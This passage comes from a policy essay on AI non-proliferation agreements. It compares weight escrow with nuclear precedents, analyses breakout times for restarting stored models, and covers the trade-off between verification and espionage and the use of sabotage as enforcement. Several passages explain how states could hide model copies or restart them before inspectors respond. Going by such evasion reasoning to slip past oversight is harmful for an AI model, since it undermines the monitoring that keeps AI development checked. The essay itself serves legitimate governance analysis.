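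Real holders would be less independent than this. Three allied governments could agree in secret to release the model, and one flaw in the equipment could expose every share.

Escrow controls the copy that the owner deposits but does not prove that it is the only one. Suppose the United States deposited the model and secretly kept another copy. The other holders could confirm that the deposited file was genuine and refuse every request to release it, yet American engineers could still run the hidden copy. To the other holders, this would look the same as an honest deposit.

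Escrow could still be useful because an owner who expects to get a model back has less reason to hide a copy than one who has to destroy it. Inspectors would also gain a reference copy. If they found a suspicious model in use, the escrow holders could run the deposited model and compare the two models' answers.

Escrow of this kind is less developed than the other schemes. None of the treaty drafts discussed here sets out a *k*-of-*n* arrangement for weights, and the three-of-five example only combines published cryptography with hardware that doesn't exist yet. Finke cites a related idea in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. That would control the chips instead of the weights, and Finke's recommendations assume that states won't have such a system.

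### Nuclear precedents for custody

The United States considered international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities soon after the Second World War. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan by advisers led by David Lilienthal. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. They wanted an international authority to control uranium supplies and to own and run the plants that could produce bomb material. The authority would spread these plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know and would have similar plants on theirs.

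The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the negotiations failed, partly because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Two AI powers could have the same argument about who gives up its models first, and it would be harder to settle because neither could verify that the other had deleted its models.

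The Acheson-Lilienthal plan resembles a joint AI facility more than escrow. Under a similar plan for AI, an international authority could own large clusters of chips in different countries, and a government that seized one would struggle to hide the seizure. But someone could copy the weights from a cluster without seizing it, and the other countries might never find out.

The IAEA's founding Statute, which governments approved in 1956, comes closer to escrow. To prevent stockpiling, Article XII allows the agency, in projects under its safeguards, to require states to deposit with it any fissile material beyond what they need for peaceful uses. The agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for a permitted use.

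Governments have never put this provision into practice. From 1978 to 1982 a group of experts studied how the IAEA might store surplus plutonium, but they couldn't agree on a system. One major dispute was over when the agency should release the material. Countries that planned to use plutonium as fuel wanted easy access to it, while others wanted proof of how it would be used.

The IAEA has had more success with a stock that it owns. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium in Kazakhstan as a reserve for countries whose normal supply fails. Only countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved questions about their compliance can buy from the reserve. These conditions are fairly clear and were in place before anyone needed the fuel. They are also easier to accept because no country had to give up its own uranium.

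Unlike a state that deposits plutonium, an owner that deposits a model gives up nothing unless it also deletes every other copy.

Encryption can be harder to bypass than the locks on nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes needed to use them. Many specialists thought Ukrainian engineers could eventually have bypassed the controls. Someone who has a well-encrypted file but not the key can work on it for decades without success, as long as nobody finds a way to break the encryption.

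### Ending a pause and releasing the weights

An escrow agreement also needs rules for how it ends. Finke compared the exit terms of earlier treaties, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. None lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set a duration or let a member leave after giving notice, which is how the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002.

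Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions that might have to be met before their restrictions are lifted: a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, broad agreement that the methods would also work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They leave open the details and who would decide.

Conditions for ending an agreement are hard to write because they should reflect the real danger and also be easy to verify. For example, an agreement could last until there is a model that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to trick one well-protected system, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have ended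 too early.

Finke therefore recommends a temporary agreement. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits on training. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. The rule is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

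Four months' notice would give other governments a useful warning that a state intended to use a stored model again, but it would not lengthen the restart. The state could prepare its chips and software during the notice period and have the model running within an hour of the period ending, or it could start early. Finke similarly worries that developers who expect a pause to end on a fixed date can spend its last months preparing for the next race.

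Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to a deposited model when its owner leaves the agreement. If the holders have to return it promptly, as the IAEA Statute requires for fissile material, the owner can get it back by giving notice. If they can keep it, the owner risks losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and so has a strong reason to hide a copy before depositing it.

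## Whether retained weights make an agreement less stable

A government that has kept a copy of a banned model, openly or in secret, can restart it whenever it decides the agreement no longer serves its interests. Its rivals know this and may have kept copies of their own. Nuclear strategists have long debated a similar situation, in which states give up their bombs but can still rebuild them. Some think the ability to rebuild would make every crisis more dangerous, while others think it would deter cheating, because a state that rebuilt its bombs could expect its rivals to do the same.

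### The fear of rearming second

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, doubted that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he described a state's nuclear capability as a schedule of how many weapons it could build and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that had already built some might need only weeks.

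Schelling also expected governments to hide material. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought only a whistleblower could make hiding it risky. Even a government that wanted disarmament to last would have to assume that others had hidden some, and would do the same. If a major war then seemed likely, every former nuclear power would rush to rearm for fear of finishing second, even if none of them had wanted the agreement to fail. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. States would therefore have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of targets to attack first.

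*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) describes related objections by two other strategists. Herman Kahn argued that disarmament makes small violations more valuable. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when countries have thousands each, but could be decisive if nobody else has any. Kenneth Waltz thought only existing weapons can deter. He worried that an aggressor could seize a city before its victim had time to rearm, and then count on the victim being reluctant to start a nuclear war over it.

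### The case for deterrence without weapons

The writer Jonathan Schell drew the opposite conclusion in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so he proposed using that knowledge to protect a ban. States would destroy their weapons but agree to stay ready to build new ones, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". If one state broke the ban, the others would rearm and restore the old balance, so no state would have a reason to seek an advantage it couldn't keep.

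Schell did not think that inspectors or sanctions could replace the threat of rearmament when a great power was the violator. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if Russia broke a ban on nuclear weapons, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. Schell did explain why states might keep their promise, so a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* was unfair to complain that he had no answers beyond demanding that the superpowers agree. But his explanation works only if other countries can rearm fast enough to deny the violator its advantage.

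The defence analyst Michael Mazarr proposed a less drastic version in the 1990s, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would keep their warheads, missiles and fissile material but store the parts separately, so they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. He recognised that a state could gain enormous leverage from its first few weapons if it reassembled them before its rivals did. But he thought governments were highly unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had put them together.

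Ford finds this too optimistic because the faster state would have a strong reason to strike while it had a monopoly, unless the slower state's ability to rebuild could survive an attack. He accepts that the idea could play a smaller role, since the United States has already reduced its reserve of warheads partly by relying on its ability to make new ones. But the United States kept many weapons ready to fire, so its experience is weak evidence about a world with none.

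Both sides of this dispute accept that states could rearm, but they disagree about whether a head start of a few weeks would be worth having and whether the state that fell behind could still catch up.

### Studies of nuclear latency and conflict

No group of states has disarmed and then relied on its ability to rebuild, so researchers have studied countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not done so. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build weapons. They found preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to threaten or attack a country with this capacity.

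Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected Iran's nuclear industry to do more harm than good to the country's security and economy. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 fit that prediction, but one case cannot settle whether the statistical finding is correct.

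Researchers also disagree about whether latent states start more conflicts. *When personalism matters* (2024) reports that some studies find they do and others find no relationship, and suggests that earlier work overlooked how far power in each state was concentrated in one leader. In *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom used data on countries and their leaders from 1945 to 2004. They found that hawkish leaders were more likely than dovish ones to start disputes, but only in states without latency.

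These studies can show that latency and conflict occur together, but they have difficulty showing that one causes the other. A country with dangerous neighbours may build an enrichment plant because it already expects conflict. There are also few latent states, and the result can depend on whether a researcher counts small laboratories or only full-sized plants. *Atomic Ambiguity*, which examines latency and cooperation, calls the existing literature "nascent and incomplete".

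In later work, Matthew Fuhrmann tries to explain when latency helps. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he describes three threats a latent state can make: to build a bomb if provoked, to use one later in a war, or to leave an attacker unsure whether it already has one. In 1977, for example, a Yugoslav general warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Such threats succeed only sometimes. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) argues that they are most likely to succeed when the state can produce fissile material, convinces others that it is not already building a bomb, and faces stakes high enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to meet these conditions.

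The statistics are weak evidence for either side when applied to AI agreements, because they cover single states facing all kinds of threats, not two rivals that have both promised to give something up. Fuhrmann's conditions are more useful because a negotiator can ask whether a government with stored weights could meet them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Some strategists think AI is similar enough to nuclear technology for the old theories to apply. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put AI in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it has both civilian and military uses and could cause mass destruction. They compare chips to uranium, as a material that governments can track and withhold.

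AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Governments also can't withhold any input to AI as easily as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and companies have good commercial reasons to spread their models widely. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its performance. The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

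The objection about chips is overstated. Some chips are smuggled past export controls, but inspectors can still count the chips at a declared site and track new ones from the factory, which they cannot do with copies of a file. The argument about gradual value matters more for stored weights. If it is right, a hidden model is worth only its advantage over the best model that everyone is allowed to use. Restarting it also restores a known level of capability, which experts on both sides may have tested before the model was withdrawn.

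Kahn's point about small violations then applies to AI as well. If an agreement lets both sides run strong models, a side that cheats gains little from running a slightly stronger one. If governments instead destroy their best models to lengthen breakout time, any surviving copy becomes more valuable.

### Known copies, hidden copies and unequal models

Schell's argument depends on each side knowing that the other can respond. A hidden copy gives its holder insurance or an opportunity to cheat, but it deters nobody while it stays hidden. Declared copies could work as Schell intended. Each government might store a model that the other had tested, with an agreement that either could restart its own if the other restarted first. Schelling briefly considered something similar for nuclear weapons, in which both sides would rebuild small arsenals under the inspections already in place for disarmament.

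Stored weights make Fuhrmann's requirement of reassurance hard to meet. A country with an enrichment plant can let inspectors confirm that it is not making weapons-grade uranium, but a country with a stored model cannot easily show that it isn't running a second copy on a few dozen chips elsewhere. Its rivals may suspect that it has already restarted the model and feel they have to restart theirs.

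In another respect, stored weights suit Schell's scheme better than nuclear factories do. Ford argued that the slower state must be able to rebuild after an attack. A government can keep copies of a model in ten vaults, and an attacker would have to find all of them. The chips are more exposed, especially if the government needs thousands of them. A state that restarted first might be able to damage its rival's large data centres, but it probably could not stop the rival from running a few copies of the model.

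Escrow could weaken this protection. Schelling warned against storing warheads under international supervision far from their missiles, because an enemy could disable the weapon by attacking the warhead, the missile or the transport between them. In an escrow scheme, the encrypted file is easy to duplicate, but the key holders and the approved hardware are not. If a government counted on its deposited model to respond to a violation, its rival could try to destroy the hardware or persuade the key holders to withhold their keys.

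The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when one side's stored model is much better than the other's, or when a model can speed up the development of its successors. A country with 50 warheads can still deter one with 100, because even a few explosions would be an unacceptable loss. But a lead in AI might keep growing. Suppose one government restarts a model that does research at ten times the normal speed, and its rival notices after 30 days. The rival works at normal speed until then, and immediately restarts its own model when it notices. The table shows how many days' worth of normal research each would have done by day 90.

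| Rival's model | First government | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, ten times normal speed | 900 days | 630 days | 270 days |
| Half as fast, five times normal speed | 900 days | 330 days | 570 days |

If the two models are equally fast, the gap stops growing once the rival restarts its own. The rival then stays 27 calendar days behind, because by day 90 it has done as much as the first government had done by day 63. If the rival's model is slower, it falls further behind every day, and restarting it is a poor response to the violation. These speeds are illustrative assumptions. Research needs chips for experiments, so a model that worked ten times faster would not necessarily produce results ten times faster. If both sides had little spare computing power, the head start might be worth only a few weeks of ordinary work.

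Another difference is that, in a crisis, a government has no way to show that it has left its model in storage. Cold War strategists wanted preparations for war to be either too discreet to alarm an enemy or so visible that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them. Restarting one copy of a model is discreet, so it may not provoke an immediate reaction. But each side could suspect the other of a secret restart, and that suspicion could cause a race to restart even if neither side had begun one.

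### Timing under the three kinds of restraint

The timing condition shows when these fears are justified. Suppose inspectors take 30 days to detect a violation and governments take another 60 to respond effectively, so the response comes on day 90. Suppose also that a holder needs three days to restart a stored model, which is slow because engineers have started one in under an hour. Retraining the model takes 145 days on 100,000 chips, as calculated earlier, and further training uses a tenth of the original computation. The last column assumes that the holder has deleted every copy and must retrain the model first. It ignores the few days needed to start a model after training.

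| Restraint | Violation | Breakout time with a stored copy | Breakout time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | Train a new model of the same size on 100,000 chips | 145 days | 145 days |
| No deployment | Run a few copies of the withdrawn model | 3 days | 145 days |
| No modification | Fine-tune the model overnight | 4 days | 146 days |
| No modification | Further training on 100,000 chips | 2 weeks | 159 days |
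| No modification | Further training on 10,000 chips | 145 days | 4.4 years |

Under a ban on training, the response comes 55 days before the new model is ready, whether or not anyone has kept an old one. This margin shrinks as chips multiply and training methods improve. If the number of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the margin disappears after about four months, when training takes less than 90 days. If the number of chips stays fixed but training becomes three times more efficient each year, the margin disappears after about five months. With both trends, it disappears after little more than two months. These figures cover only the final training run. A new and stronger model would also require research, which would give inspectors more time unless a stored model could do much of it.

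Under a ban on deployment, an owner who kept a copy of the forbidden model runs it for 87 days before anyone acts, while an owner without one is still retraining the model when the response comes. Faster inspections could help only if governments had agreed on their response in advance. In the earlier example of daily checks, inspectors found a model on monitored chips after a day and a half on average. If an agreement allowed them to shut the chips down within another day, the total would be two and a half days, just under the assumed restart time. They would still be too late if the restart took an hour, and would have no chance if the chips were hidden.

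Chips matter more if the ban is meant to prevent large-scale use. Running 100,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take at least 1,800 chips. If a government had to acquire and install these secretly and needed four months to do it, its breakout time would be about 123 days, and the response would come in time. If it already had the same chips in a legal data centre, its breakout time would be only three days.

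A ban on modification falls between these cases. Nobody can respond quickly enough to stop overnight fine-tuning of a stored model, so an agreement can only try to deter it. Whether the agreement can stop more extensive further training depends on how many chips the violator has. If the response takes 90 days, the limit is about 16,000 chips, compared with about 160,000 for a completely new training run. Inspectors would therefore have to account for smaller clusters to enforce a ban on modification than to enforce a ban on new training.

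Breakout is also not always the moment when the damage occurs. A restarted model may have to work for some time before its holder gains anything that others can't undo. A response can still prevent that if

**detection time + response time < restart time + time needed to do the damage**

Retained weights are most dangerous to an agreement when the forbidden model can do something irreversible quickly and with few chips. A response on day 90 would be much too late if a government needed only a week to design a weapon, but it would come about halfway through if the government needed six months of automated research to gain a decisive lead. Retained weights are less dangerous when the violator needs a large cluster for months, because inspectors can look for the cluster and have time to find it.

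### Better monitoring and the fear of spying

Shorter detection times require closer monitoring, which governments may refuse. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, because inspections could provide both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspection.

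Daley bases his argument on a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival complies. But the access that allows this may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later war. A state can therefore need more access than its rival can safely give, which leaves no agreement that both would accept. The problem is worst when outsiders can't see enough from a distance and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

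Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have few other uses, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checked how the chips were used could learn how quickly a state can expand its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

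Better sensors do not necessarily solve this. An analyst with better software can detect more violations in the same data, but can also infer more secrets from that data, including from records collected years earlier. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rivals less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

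Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the problem is probably worse with stored weights. To check a training limit, inspectors mainly need to know how much computation took place, but to make sure that nobody is running a withdrawn model, they have to know which models are running. They may need to see prompts and answers to enforce bans on particular uses. Under the timing condition, these are also the violations that inspectors must detect fastest.

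Daley recommends "filterability", which means that inspectors should receive only the information that shows compliance, and the data centre's owner should be able to check what they have collected and kept. Researchers have reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Daley also suggests that governments test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, which would be much too slow for AI.

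He also warns that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model have "information, not a warning". By then, the violator's breakout time in the table has fallen from 145 days to three. Seizing the cluster would limit how widely the violator could use the model, but would not remove the model. Inspectors therefore have to monitor training as it happens, and governments have to be ready to stop it.

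Both sides also have to want warning. Daley thinks they will value it if neither expects a lasting advantage from being slightly ahead. A government that believes a large lead will become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring by its rival. For this reason, he calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history can help with designing inspections, but the mutual vulnerability that made some nuclear agreements acceptable may not exist in AI.

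### Sabotage as a response to breakout

If inspections and diplomacy are too slow, a government could attack the other side's AI project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which any state that tried to monopolise the most powerful AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by secretly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke each level of attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

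The MIRI Technical Governance Team includes a similar threat in its plans for an international halt. Members could request inspections within 24 hours and respond to a violation with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of hardware. The team recognises that a state may still rush to build superintelligence if it expects to finish before anyone can stop it. Other states with their own chips might then leave the agreement and join the race, because they could not be sure sabotage would work.

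Sabotage is best suited to enforcing a ban on training. A large run occupies a visible site for months, and an attacker who damages the cluster gains time even without finding every copy of the model. Sabotage could also shorten the 60-day response assumed above, if governments had prepared the attack in advance. It is much less useful against stored weights. Destroying a data centre leaves backups elsewhere untouched, and an attacker would have to find a rack of 32 chips, which is a small target. Here too, the chips are the part that others can reach. The MIRI team points out that a country without many chips could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost.

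Preparing for sabotage would also recreate part of what Schelling feared, a world in which each state keeps a list of targets to attack before its rivals finish rearming. The attacks on Iran damaged nuclear sites but also broke inspectors' continuous record of the uranium. In AI, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how their owners use them, and a government planning an attack would want the same information. A state that expected its rivals to choose targets from inspection reports would have good reason to hide some of its chips and a copy of its best model from inspectors.
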